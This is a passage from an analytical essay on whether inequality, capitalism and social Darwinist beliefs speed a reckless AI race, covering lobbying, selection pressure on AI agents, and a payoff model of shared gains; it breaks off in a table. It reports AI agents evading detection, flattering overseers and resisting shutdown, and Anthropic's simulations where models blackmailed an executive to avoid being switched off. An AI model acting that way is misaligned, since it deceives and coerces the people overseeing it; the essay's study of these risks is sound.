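Astral Codex Ten gives eight reasons to doubt that the distribution of wealth would become permanent. For example, AI might kill everyone, property might lose its meaning, or voters might tax the very rich heavily once economic growth no longer depended on them. The blog describes the last as quite likely. But a founder who believed the distribution would become permanent would have the same reason to hurry even if that belief was wrong.

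### Who can pay

Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had cost more than $100 million. In January 2025 Microsoft said it expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year, and the largest technology companies have raised their budgets since then. Only a few companies and governments can spend on this scale.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how wealth could become concentrated in even fewer hands. In this scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up other businesses, including energy and logistics firms, until a large part of the world economy has disappeared into what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole". Because the technology matters for national security, the companies also become partners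 of the state. They could then damage a firm or a whole country by cutting off its access to AI.

Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case, and says it depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading companies. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. V3 performed nearly as well as the best American models. If competitors can stay this close for so little money, high spending may give the leaders only a short lead.

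Few competitors may also be safer than many, as Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found in their model of the race. But the expense can also make delay more costly. Suppose a company owns $100 billion of chips that lose a third of their value each year. During a six-month pause, the chips would lose about $17 billion in value, whether or not the company used them. The company could still use them to serve customers or run safety tests, so not all of that money would be wasted. But investors who had paid for the next model would have to wait longer for a return, and the company would still owe interest to its lenders.

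The inequality that limits who can build is mainly between organisations, and it can arise without rich individuals. Even if all households were equally wealthy, their savings could go into pension funds that finance one enormous laboratory. A government could also raise the money through taxes, as the United States did for the Manhattan Project.

Private fortunes have mattered more in starting new competitors. When OpenAI began in 2015, a group of backers that included Elon Musk and Peter Thiel pledged $1 billion. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on AI safety, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. People who worried about the danger of AI helped create two of the leading developers, and both might have struggled to start without large private fortunes. In these cases concentrated wealth added rivals to the race, which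 is the opposite of the effect critics usually describe.

### Influence over the rules

Even if a few companies decide how much risk to take, governments can overrule them. Concentrated wealth could weaken this check through elite capture, in which the rich get public institutions to serve their own interests. Schmidt and Juijn think captured institutions would invest less in public goods, including protection against catastrophe. They cite oil, gas and weapons as concentrated industries that are well organised to influence law and whose interests are probably more short-term than the public's.

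An elite might also be more far-sighted than the voters. Wealthy donors fund a lot of research on existential risk, and rich people may be more patient than poor ones. Schmidt and Juijn reply that lower income inequality would still leave some donors rich enough to give. They also doubt that patient individuals would produce patient policy, because lobbying usually exploits short-lived opportunities, while a long-term plan would need many members of the elite to work together for years. A society that gave up its power to check the elite might not get it back if trusting the elite turned out badly.

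Recent American politics offers several tests, and the results are mixed:

- In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed the milder SB 53.
- In 2025 technology companies and investors supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
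- In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules.
- In February 2026 Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation.

The 99–1 vote suggests that the wealthy cannot simply buy whatever they want. The veto looks more like the result of influence, but Newsom's stated reason was that the bill judged models by their size and not by how people used them, and we can't know whether he would have decided differently without the lobbying. The election spending is easier to interpret, because people who spend $100 million on politicians usually expect something in return. Some of that money came from personal fortunes, so wealth inequality in society affects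 election spending more directly than it affects the cost of building a model.

Some of the money, including Anthropic's donation, supports more care. But the main sponsors on both sides have a stake in AI companies, which is hardly reassuring for anyone worried about elite capture.

Some authors expect the rich to gain far more political power later. Carvalho argues that elites have always needed other people as workers, innovators and soldiers. If AI and robots could do all this work, elites would have less reason to pay for public education or share income. Democratic institutions that developed under this mutual dependence might then break down. Astral Codex Ten summarises the same argument about states, which have had a selfish reason to keep their populations educated and free.

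If Carvalho is right, the consequences could be terrible, but they would come too late to explain why a first superintelligence was unaligned. People would become dispensable only once AI could do nearly all their work, and a superintelligence might already exist by then. Before that, the expectation of losing power might lead ordinary people to demand slower development and some powerful people to want it faster.

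### Trust and cooperation

Schmidt and Juijn also argue that inequality harms a society's ability to act together. They study inequality of income after taxes and transfers within rich countries, roughly the members of the OECD, and mostly leave out wealth and differences between countries. They ask only whether a little less inequality than today would be better, and do not recommend how to achieve it.

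They say openly that direct evidence is unavailable, since research that tested human extinction "is unlikely to get ethics approval". They therefore include weak evidence, give it little weight and ask which way it points overall. Apart from elite capture, their case has these main steps:

1. Unequal societies tend to have less social trust. People who distrust each other and their institutions are worse at providing public goods, and reducing existential risk often requires public goods.
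2. Inequality may increase political polarisation, which raises the risk of conflict within and between countries. Conflicts and arms races make it more likely that someone will launch a dangerous technology, including misaligned AI.
3. Equal societies may encourage solidarity and concern for future generations, while unequal ones may reinforce competition and attract leaders who value it. A more cooperative society might acquire the wisdom to handle AI before it acquires the technology.
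4. Inequality in rich countries seems to increase carbon emissions, and climate change could destabilise institutions.

Schmidt and Juijn mention AI in steps 2 and 3, but the studies they rely on measure other things. One found that more equal countries had fewer deaths in natural disasters than unequal countries of similar wealth. This may be evidence of how well a society copes with a shock, but coping with a flood is very different from a laboratory's decision about whether to delay a release.

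Schmidt and Juijn cite research that found a correlation of up to 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match) between income inequality and polarisation between the parties in the US House of Representatives. Any two things that rise steadily over the same decades will be highly correlated, even if neither affects the other. They warn that polarisation may cause inequality, or that something else may cause both. They give the same warning about the finding that more equal countries give more foreign aid and score better on an index of peacefulness. They still think it reasonable to give some credence to a causal link.

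These studies do not establish how large the effect is. Suppose each of three links has an even chance of holding: that inequality lowers trust, that lower trust weakens oversight of AI, and that weaker oversight makes an unaligned superintelligence more likely. If the links are independent, there is a 12.5 percent chance that all three hold. That is enough for Schmidt and Juijn's case, because they argue that the considerations on the other side are weaker. They do not claim that reducing inequality would be the best way to reduce existential risk.

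One of those opposing considerations is that more equal countries may grow faster and so develop dangerous technology sooner. A study of OECD countries found that a fall of one point in the Gini coefficient (on a scale of 0 to 100) went with about 0.15 percentage points more economic growth a year. But richer countries may be better at managing dangers, and the growth might go into something other than AI. Schmidt and Juijn leave the question open, noting that a new Cold War could slow overall growth and still speed up weapons research.

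Some supporters of a basic income make a similar argument about poverty. They say that poor people find it harder to plan for the long term, trust institutions less and are warier of international cooperation, so a society with less poverty would be more careful about AGI. Much of the evidence comes from surveys that compare richer people with poorer ones. These surveys can't establish that poverty makes people impatient, because patience may lead people to earn more.

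In 2017 Finland chose 2,000 unemployed people at random and gave them €560 a month without conditions. In a later survey, recipients reported more trust in other people and in institutions than a comparison group did, though fewer than a third of the recipients answered. The payment was about the same size as the basic unemployment benefit, so the difference probably came from removing the conditions and not from reducing inequality. The study also did not measure recipients' views on how quickly companies should develop AI.

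Poverty can also fall while inequality rises. If a country doubled the incomes of its poorest tenth while the founders of its AI companies became a hundred times richer, it would have less poverty and more concentrated wealth. This would be progress according to the argument about poverty, but not according to the arguments about stakes and political influence.

The greater weakness of this route is that a few companies, rather than voters, set the pace of AI research, and their executives need not share the typical citizen's attitudes. Public trust and solidarity affect these companies mainly through law. A more trusting electorate might support stricter rules or an agreement with a rival country, but it might also trust companies that promised to regulate themselves. South Africa has the highest income inequality on record but no frontier developer, so inequality does not create a race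 on its own, whatever its effect on attitudes.

### Cause or effect

Wealth has become more concentrated as the AI race has sped up, and the race has surely caused some of that concentration. When investors think that one of a few companies may build AGI, they bid up those companies' shares, and the founders become billionaires. The numbers of billionaires and AI laboratories would therefore rise together even if wealth had no effect on how carefully anyone worked.

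The pledge that helped to start OpenAI came before the present AI fortunes, and was large partly because its backers were already rich from earlier technology companies. The money behind Leading the Future, which pays for political campaigns about AI rules, came partly from people who have profited from the AI boom. This is reasonable evidence that private fortunes have affected who competes and who lobbies, but weaker evidence that they have made any developer less careful.

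### Capitalism or competition

In the broadest version of premise 4, the whole economic system is to blame. *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, a forum essay by the pseudonymous A. Nobody, argues that capitalism rewards whoever moves fastest and that safety is inherently unprofitable, so careful companies will lose to reckless ones. It argues that if any company or government held back, another would take its place, and concludes that there is no realistic way to stop AGI before it escapes human control.

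Most of this is the race argument, stated without its uncertainty. But care is sometimes profitable, and in 2026 companies slowed parts of their work without being legally required to. According to the essay, someone with enough computing power could build AGI in a basement. If so, the concentration of capital would matter less than the essay claims, because the danger would no longer come mainly from a few rich companies.

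The author wrote the essay with ChatGPT's help and included the chatbot's opinion that he had thought the matter through better than 99.99 percent of people. One commenter replied that a language model tends to adopt its user's framing, so its agreement is weak evidence that the argument is true. The argument may still be true, but the endorsement doesn't support it.

Planned economies have competed recklessly too. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union built the Mayak plutonium plant in a hurry to match the American atomic bomb. The plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their drinking water, and in 1957 one of its waste tanks exploded. The pressure for speed came from a rival state rather than from shareholders, and Soviet citizens had no free press or independent court through which to object.

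In the comments, A. Nobody largely accepts this point, writing that all competitive pressure would have to end if humanity is to survive AGI. On that view, the cause is rivalry, which premise 1 already covers, rather than capitalism. Private ownership may still affect how many rivals there are and how fast money reaches them. A planned economy would probably not have produced OpenAI and Anthropic as separate companies, but it might have put the same engineers into a single secret project with a deadline set by its leaders' fear of another state.

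## Social Darwinism as a process of selection and as a belief

Premise 5 is that the developers who take the most risk tend to win, and that social Darwinist beliefs excuse them. The first claim describes selection, in which whatever copies or spreads faster becomes more common. The second matters only if believing that the strong ought to win changes someone's decisions. Organizations can be reckless without shareholders or a free-market creed, as the Soviet Union was in running a plutonium plant.

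### Why selection might favour selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks (2023) applies the idea of selection to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that selection may become the main force shaping them, because competition weakens the precautions people would otherwise take, and that selection usually produces selfish behaviour. If he is right on both points, the most influential AI agents will probably care little about human interests, because they would outcompete any kinder agents that some developers might build.

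Selection does not need genes. Hendrycks uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

1. Individuals differ from each other (variation).
2. Later versions resemble earlier ones (retention).
3. Some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness).

Web browsers meet all three conditions. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and insecure. Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which is now built on the same base as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival's product.

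Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet the conditions for natural selection too. Companies, armies and private users want different things, so there will probably be many different agents rather than one all-powerful system. Engineers build new models from old ones, or at least reuse their architecture and training data. Customers buy some systems more than others, and competitors imitate the successful ones.

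By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, with or without any intention to do so. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke has no malice towards the ant. Hendrycks describes several ways in which selfish traits could help an AI agent to spread:

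- A company tells its agent not to break the law, while a rival tells its own agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options and will sometimes do better.
- People reward an AI for answers they believe are right. Once it knows more than they do, it can gain by telling them what they expect to hear.
- An agent that a company has built into all its operations is hard to switch off, so it survives when simpler ones do not.
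- An agent that acquires money and influence achieves more for its owner, who then has reason to keep it and copy it.

Selection can change a population even when the advantage is small. Suppose 10 percent of the agents in use will break rules when they can get away with it, and in each round of releases companies copy these agents 1.2 times as often as the rest. After 13 rounds the rule-breakers make up 54 percent of the agents, and after 20 rounds 81 percent. A species might take thousands of years to change that much, but Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually take minutes.

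Evolution also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers why AIs might not extend it to people. Vampire bats share blood with bats that have failed to feed, which benefits the donor if the favour is returned, but AI agents could expect favours from people only while people had something to offer. Animals help their relatives because relatives carry many of the same genes, but an AI would be much more closely related to other AIs than to any human. Groups whose members help each other may outcompete less cooperative groups, but a group of very capable AIs might gain nothing by including people.

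A wise AI might also become moral by reasoning. Hendrycks replies that relying on this requires believing that moral truths exist, that reason can find them, that they are good for humans, and that AIs would act on them. An AI that wanted as much pleasure in the world as possible might conclude that digital minds would make better use of the space and energy that people consume.

Hendrycks's historical evidence is how AI has changed. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing millions of games against itself, and its makers could not inspect its reasoning in the same way. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned. This is good evidence that competition favours performance over transparency, but it does not show that competition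 has favoured selfishness. His definition of selfishness is also very broad. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, but the same standard would make the power loom selfish.

### Domesticated machines

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders let some dogs have more offspring than others. Many breeds are still meek and obedient, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that follows only when nobody is choosing.

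Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as something that can be more or less Darwinian. AI development differs from the textbook case in several ways:

| | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely deliberate design, with some trial and error |
| Size of the changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
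| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| What decides which variants spread | Survival and reproduction, with nobody choosing | People's decisions about what to build, release and buy |

Boudry and Friederich regard the last difference as the most important. The usual test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction, and so far humans decide which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and letting them compete. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree that Hendrycks's warning could then apply. Domesticated systems, in their sense, are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed lethal ones, just as some breeders have produced fighting dogs.

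Companies can make rule-breaking agents less common without catching all of them, just as breeders don't have to catch every bad animal. In the invented example, if companies find and withdraw a fifth of the rule-breaking agents in every round, the rule-breakers spread only 0.96 times as fast as the other agents. After 20 rounds, their share has fallen from 10 percent to less than 5.

Companies have to recognise rule-breakers to keep them from spreading. If the rule-breakers hide so well that companies catch only a twentieth of them in each round, their share rises to about 60 percent after 20 rounds. Boudry and Friederich object that deception cannot explain where selfishness came from, because an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. For the process to count as Darwinian, they add, each generation would also have to be slightly more selfish than the one before without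 its designers ever responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. But ordinary training might produce a few selfish agents by accident, and selection would then only need to spread the ones that people failed to notice.

Breeders can also reward something other than what they want. Hendrycks describes a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 for pulling a drowning child from the Seine. The dog kept rescuing children until people realised that it was pushing them in.

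Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave out another reason to expect dangerous AI, which is that power and self-preservation would help with almost any goal. An AI could acquire these aims in a single training run, without competing against anything. If their reply succeeds, it rules out one route to an unaligned superintelligence but not this one.

### When competition makes the choice

Boudry and Friederich recognise that market competition can produce results that no competitor intended, but they argue that even ruthless competition differs from blind selection and need not favour selfish systems. For example, a breeder who has to sell his dogs will breed what buyers want. Boudry and Friederich also compare AI with two other accident-prone technologies, nuclear energy and aviation.

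Aviation is an encouraging example of competition because crashes are hard to hide. A crash kills the airline's own customers, and investigators usually find the cause, so an unsafe airline loses business, and regulators and insurers penalize it too. Buyers of AI agents will similarly avoid a system that steals from them or ignores their instructions. Like a breeder whose dog has bitten someone, developers tightened their controls after the break-ins of 2026.

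Buyers have much less reason to reject a system that harms other people on their behalf. Suppose an insurance company can choose an agent that wrongly refuses 3 percent of valid claims, with reasons so plausible that hardly anyone appeals. The company would save money and could charge lower premiums, which would draw customers away from honest rivals. Competition would therefore favour an agent that is fully domesticated and loyal to its owner but harms claimants.

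The reply therefore holds better for agents that visibly turn on their owners than for agents that harm everybody else. An unaligned superintelligence would eventually turn on its owners, but perhaps only when it was too powerful for them to withdraw it. Until then it might look like an excellent product, and a developer with a close rival would have little time to investigate.

Human control over the breeding of AI systems may also weaken gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AIs that help develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors reduce human control, and they count this as selfish behaviour whatever the AI intends. AI agents already do much of OpenAI's research work, though people still decide which models to release. If AI systems took over that decision, Boudry and Friederich think they would probably plan their own development, so selection would still not be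 blind. But it could still be dangerous for people if the AI systems had aims of their own.

### Could competition remove what people value?

Competition might produce a terrible future even if no AI ever disobeyed its owner. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) questions the "Panglossian" view that evolution has brought steady progress and will continue to do so. He argues that past progress is weak evidence that progress will continue, because observers exist only on planets where evolution has produced intelligent beings. If life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, every observer would still see a history of success.

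He describes two ways in which further progress in technology could go wrong. Both assume that people can copy human minds into computers. In the first, the copied minds outsource arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals gradually replace the copies that insist on doing these things for themselves. The result could be a rich and very complex civilisation in which nobody is conscious. In the second, the workers remain conscious, but those who prosper do only repetitive work, without friendship, music or play.

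Bostrom argues that the conditions that made human pleasures useful may be temporary. Hardly any men spend their time donating sperm, though it would give them the most descendants, because human desires evolved in different circumstances. Children also take years to grow up, which has helped economic growth outpace population growth. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly. Without limits on copying, their population could grow until each copy earned barely enough to keep running, and those that spent anything on leisure would make fewer copies. Bostrom does not claim that this will happen.

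Play might survive as a form of advertising, as a peacock's tail shows its owner's health, though Bostrom thinks an auditor could probably provide the same information with fewer resources. He also points out that beings who enjoyed life might keep their numbers and still lose, if others took nearly all the space and energy they could have used.

An agent with humane values could avoid this selection by working as hard as its most ruthless competitor now and enjoying the proceeds later. Its values would then no longer affect its success, so competition would not select among values.

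The plan works only if the agent that benefits from the gains has the same values as the one that earned them. Over a long period, an AI would have to modify itself many times or design successors, and checking that each new version had the right aims would take resources. Suppose two populations of AI agents start out equal, but the one that checks its successors has a 10 percent lower growth factor in every generation. After 50 generations, it makes up only about 0.5 percent of the total. AI systems that develop their own successors would therefore face the same competitive pressure against safety as companies that develop AI.

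Preserving values from one generation of AIs to the next might eventually take very little effort. Bostrom expects advanced error-correction to make accidental copying mistakes negligible, and an AI might be able to inspect its successor much more easily than people can inspect an AI. He is less confident that anyone could foresee how a mind would change as it learned, or what would happen when it combined parts taken from other minds. Even if a population that neglected to preserve its values won the competition, its descendants might want nothing that its founders wanted. Whether competition would continue to shape values therefore depends on how easily an intelligent agent can guarantee its successors' aims. Nobody knows this, because alignment researchers are still trying to solve the same problem for current systems.

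Bostrom concludes that if competition leads to such futures, a local power could not resist it for long, because less scrupulous rivals would overtake it. He argues that only a single authority at the highest level could change which traits succeed. Such an authority would be the kind of dominant actor that critics of concentrated power worry about.

### Spencer, Sumner and the label

The history of the belief that the strong should win is more confusing than the usual account, in which American defenders of unregulated capitalism in the late nineteenth century took their ideas from Charles Darwin through the English philosopher Herbert Spencer and the Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner.

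Spencer invented the phrase "survival of the fittest", but he published a theory of evolution before Darwin's. He agreed with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck that parents pass on abilities they have acquired by effort. He believed that competition made people work to improve themselves and that their children inherited the improvement. Darwin's theory, by contrast, depends on chance variation and does not guarantee progress.

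Sumner sometimes defended millionaires as products of natural selection, but he rarely mentioned Darwin, and he disliked rule by the rich as much as he disliked socialism. He opposed tariffs that protected American industry, and in 1909 he attacked the Republican Party for using its power on behalf of the wealthy. *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism* (Leonard, 2009) relies on several historians who conclude that neither Sumner nor Herbert Spencer was much of a Darwinist, though both favoured free markets and competition.

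Neither called himself a social Darwinist. Leonard reports these counts from JSTOR, a database of scholarly journals:

| Period | Articles and reviews searched | Uses of "social Darwinism" and related forms | Uses per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1916 | over 203,000 | 11 | about 5 |
| 1916 to 1943 | over 216,000 | 49 | about 23 |
| 1944 to May 2007 | 2,475,225 | 4,258 | about 172 |

The number of uses of the term "social Darwinism" rose almost four-hundredfold between the first period and the last, but the database also grew, so the rate rose by a factor of about 32. The increase came after the historian Richard Hofstadter attached the label to Spencer and Sumner in *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944). Before that, the few people who used it usually meant biological arguments for militarism and war between nations or races. Leonard found only two uses about Spencer and none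 about Sumner before a 1941 article by Hofstadter.

Hofstadter disliked both free markets and biological explanations of society, and Leonard argues that the label "social Darwinism" let him condemn them together. Hofstadter also documented that many reformers who opposed free markets used evolutionary arguments. Lester Frank Ward, his main example of a critic of Sumner, wrote that war had been "the chief and leading condition of human progress". Hofstadter concluded that Darwinism was not inevitably a defence of competition or force.

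Historians began to revise his account in the late 1950s. According to the historian Robert Bannister, they found that few American businessmen had invoked Darwin or Spencer to justify competition or their own success. Leonard writes that businessmen more often appealed to religion, the common good and stories of poor boys who became rich by hard work. In the preface to the paperback edition of *Social Darwinism* (1988), Bannister suggests asking how people used the label in debate instead of who the social Darwinists were.

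His advice also applies to arguments about AI. Critics who call a technology investor a social Darwinist may mean only that he opposes regulation. He might oppose it because he thinks AI will cure diseases, regulators are incompetent, or China will otherwise win the AI race. None of these opinions implies that the strong deserve to defeat the weak.

### Winning and deserving to win

Some people may nevertheless believe, or half believe without saying so, that whatever wins is better. Bostrom suspects that the idea that might makes right remains "in the dark corners of some minds". He responds by imagining a plague that kills every mammal. The plague would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would think this outcome was good.

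The plague shows that fitness and merit are different properties. Something is fit if it spreads well in particular conditions, but a description of how it spread cannot alone settle whether it is good. Anyone who infers merit from fitness must also assume that whatever spreads is good, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher David Hume observed more generally in the eighteenth century that writers slide from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step.

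Hendrycks uses Nazism as an example of how an idea can win the competition for followers and still be disastrous for them. It spread quickly from a few people to millions. The Nazis promised to strengthen the German people, but millions of Germans died in the war that followed.

Winning a contest can still be evidence of a quality if the contest tests for it, as a chess tournament tests skill at chess. A race to build a superintelligence would test speed, money, access to chips and willingness to take risks. It would not test whether the winner's system shared human aims unless unsafe systems failed early enough for people to notice.

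What counts as strong also depends on conditions. Bostrom observes that laws and institutions partly determine which kinds of people and organisations succeed, so it is misleading to describe changing the rules as "helping the weak and unfit". A company that dumps waste in a river may be the fittest firm in a country without environmental law but go bankrupt in one with heavy fines.

### Should AI replace people?

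Several prominent technologists have welcomed, or at least accepted, the prospect that AI will succeed humanity. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that we should "prepare for, but not fear" an inevitable succession from humanity to AI. He asked why the smartest should not become powerful. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 he gave four reasons to expect succession:

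1. No government or organisation represents humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Someone could accept all four predictions and be horrified by them. Sutton recognises that people can choose their attitude, and suggests that they could see AI as humanity's offspring and take pride in what it achieves. The comparison has some appeal because parents expect their children to outlive them. But parents do not usually expect their children to get rid of them, and they try to shape their children's character. With an unaligned superintelligence, humanity would have failed to do this.

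Hendrycks also quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" and finds beauty in belonging to a larger development towards complexity. He also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who described Google's co-founder Larry Page as believing that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. This is Tegmark's account of a conversation, so Page might put it differently.

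Effective accelerationism is an online movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. In notes from 2022, its founders declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. They argued that physics favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this along. The investor Marc Andreessen named one of the founders among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). But he wrote there that "All the machines work for us", and he wants AI to develop fast because he expects humans to stay in charge.

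Most of these views differ from social Darwinism in what they value. A social Darwinist thinks that when stronger people defeat weaker ones, their winning makes it right. Schmidhuber values complexity, and Page, according to Tegmark, values digital minds. Presumably neither would welcome Bostrom's plague killing everyone, because it would leave the world simpler and emptier. Someone who values minds would also have reason to regret the victory of AI successors if they turned out to be unconscious.

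Effective accelerationism comes closest to social Darwinism, since it treats the direction in which nature moves as a guide to where people should go. Even if its physics were right, that would not show that people should follow nature's direction, just as fitness does not show merit. Sutton's question about the smartest also comes close, though someone could at least value intelligence for itself.

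Hendrycks argues that even people who want a grand future for AI successors have reason to be careful in building the first one. Each year of delay would lose at most a few galaxies that the successors might otherwise have settled, while a rushed mistake could lose the whole future. Evolution might also go badly for the successors, because competing AIs could spend their existence in an endless arms race.

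### Does the belief make anyone hurry?

Belief in AI successors could worsen a race by making a disaster look less bad. Suppose in the two-developer example both would lose 200 in a disaster, so each would be Careful if it expected the other to be. If one developer comes to think that replacement by AI would be half a success, it counts the loss as only 100, which is too little to make being Careful worthwhile. It then hurries whatever its rival does, and the rival has to hurry too.

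Developers might race even without believing in social Darwinism, as the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model do.

The leading companies fit this description better than that of social Darwinists. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned publicly about losing control of AI, and neither says that people should give way to it. Anthropic's argument against pausing while others continue could come from concern for the weak, but it excuses continuing just as well as a belief in the victory of the strong would. Nineteenth-century businessmen also had respectable reasons for competing, and hardly any of them relied on Darwin to justify it.

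Opposition to the belief may have affected the AI race more than the belief itself. Elon Musk has said that he argued with Larry Page about whether AI might replace humanity, that Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans, and that this was one reason he helped to found OpenAI. If his account is right, Musk's fear of Page's enthusiasm for digital successors helped to create another competitor.

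The belief that the race is inevitable is more ordinary than social Darwinism and may be the most harmful. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, even a modest chance that the other side will hold back is enough reason to hold back too, but a leader who is convinced that nobody ever holds back will put that chance at zero. He can believe this and still hate the result, so refuting social Darwinism would not change his mind, though evidence that a rival had kept an agreement might.

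Belief in survival of the fittest could still influence which researchers a laboratory recruits, or how willing a politician is to leave the outcome to the market. There is no good evidence on how many developers hold this belief or how differently they behave, and Sutton and Schmidhuber do not run any of the leading companies. Selection belongs in the argument more than belief does, because it can affect people who reject social Darwinism in every form.

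### Ruthlessness learned from people

AI systems might also become ruthless because they learned from people who were. Didier Sornette, Sandro Claudio Lera and Ke Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that language models absorb the patterns of human dealings from laws, treaties, negotiations and news reports. They use the anthropologist Alan Fiske's four basic kinds of relationship:

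- In communal sharing, members of a group treat what they have as common.
- In authority ranking, inferiors obey and superiors protect them.
- In equality matching, people take turns or return favours equally.
- In market pricing, people deal in prices, wages and other rates.

On this account, blackmail mixes authority with market pricing. The blackmailer has power over the victim and charges a price for not using it. Sornette and colleagues place it at the far end of a range that includes ultimatums, unequal treaties and contracts that a monopolist imposes. They also compare it with the American government's recent use of tariffs against its allies.

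Most human writing describes cooperation, so models are usually cooperative. Developers then strengthen this tendency by rewarding polite and helpful answers. Sornette and colleagues think such training makes coercive patterns less likely to appear but does not remove them. If the stakes are high and a model has power over someone and few other ways out, it may resort to coercion, as people often have in similar situations.

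If Sornette and colleagues are right, an unaligned superintelligence could arise without a ruthless developer or a social Darwinist creed. A model built in a perfectly equal society would still be trained on the same history books. Competition would matter mainly by affecting the situations in which companies place their models. Sornette and colleagues recommend delays and several stages of approval before AI systems make irreversible decisions, but a company in a hurry would find these steps burdensome.

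They also doubt that anyone can align AI with humanity's best interests, because people disagree about what those interests are. This disagreement is a serious problem for any plan to build a machine that serves everyone, but it matters less when judging particular failures. A system that blackmails its makers to avoid being switched off is unaligned whichever moral theory they hold.

Sornette and colleagues rely mainly on simulations that Anthropic published in June 2025, and ran no experiments of their own. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In one test, a model working for a fictional company read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

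Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the models few other choices. In a variant of the test, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested. The simulations therefore show that models can choose blackmail in an extreme case, but they are poor evidence of how often this would happen in real workplaces.

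They also leave the cause open. A model could be copying what people do under pressure, as Sornette and colleagues think. It could have worked out that blackmail would keep it running, as almost any capable agent with a goal might. Or it could have recognised the plot of a thriller and continued it as expected. To separate the first two explanations, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one of them on data without any accounts of threats or extortion, and give both access to the executive's inbox. If the model trained without those accounts threatened him just as often, it could hardly have learned to do so from human examples.

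## What sharing the gains would change

If rivals hurry because second place is worth so little, one remedy is to make it worth more. Suppose the two developers in the invented example pledge that the winner will give the loser a fraction s of the prize. Assume for now that the winner keeps its word, and that a disaster still leaves both with nothing.

### The example with a shared prize

When both developers make the same choice, the pledge makes no difference on average, because each is as likely to give the share as to receive it. Each still expects 47.5 if both are Careful and 37.5 if both are Fast.

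The pledge matters when one developer is Fast and the other Careful. The Fast developer wins without a disaster 67.5 percent of the time and then pays the Careful one. The Careful developer wins without a disaster only 9.5 percent of the time and then pays the Fast one. On average, the pledge penalizes haste and rewards care by moving 58s from the Fast developer to the Careful one, so their expected payoffs become 67.5 − 58s and 9.5 + 58s.

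This gives two thresholds:

- If the rival is Careful, being Careful too is the better choice once 67.5 − 58s falls to 47.5. That happens at s = 20/58, or about 0.345.
- If the rival is Fast, being Careful is the better choice once 9.5 + 58s rises to 37.5. That happens at s = 28/58, or about 0.483.

Below 34.5 percent both developers hurry, and above 48.3 percent both take care. In between, each does best by doing what the other does, so the result depends on whether each trusts the other to take care. The last column of the table shows how likely the rival must be to choose Careful for a developer to do best by choosing Careful too.

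| Loser's share | Payoff of a Fast developer facing a Careful one | Payoff of a Careful developer facing a Fast one | Confidence in the rival's care that justifies being Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5 | 9.5 | No level is enough |
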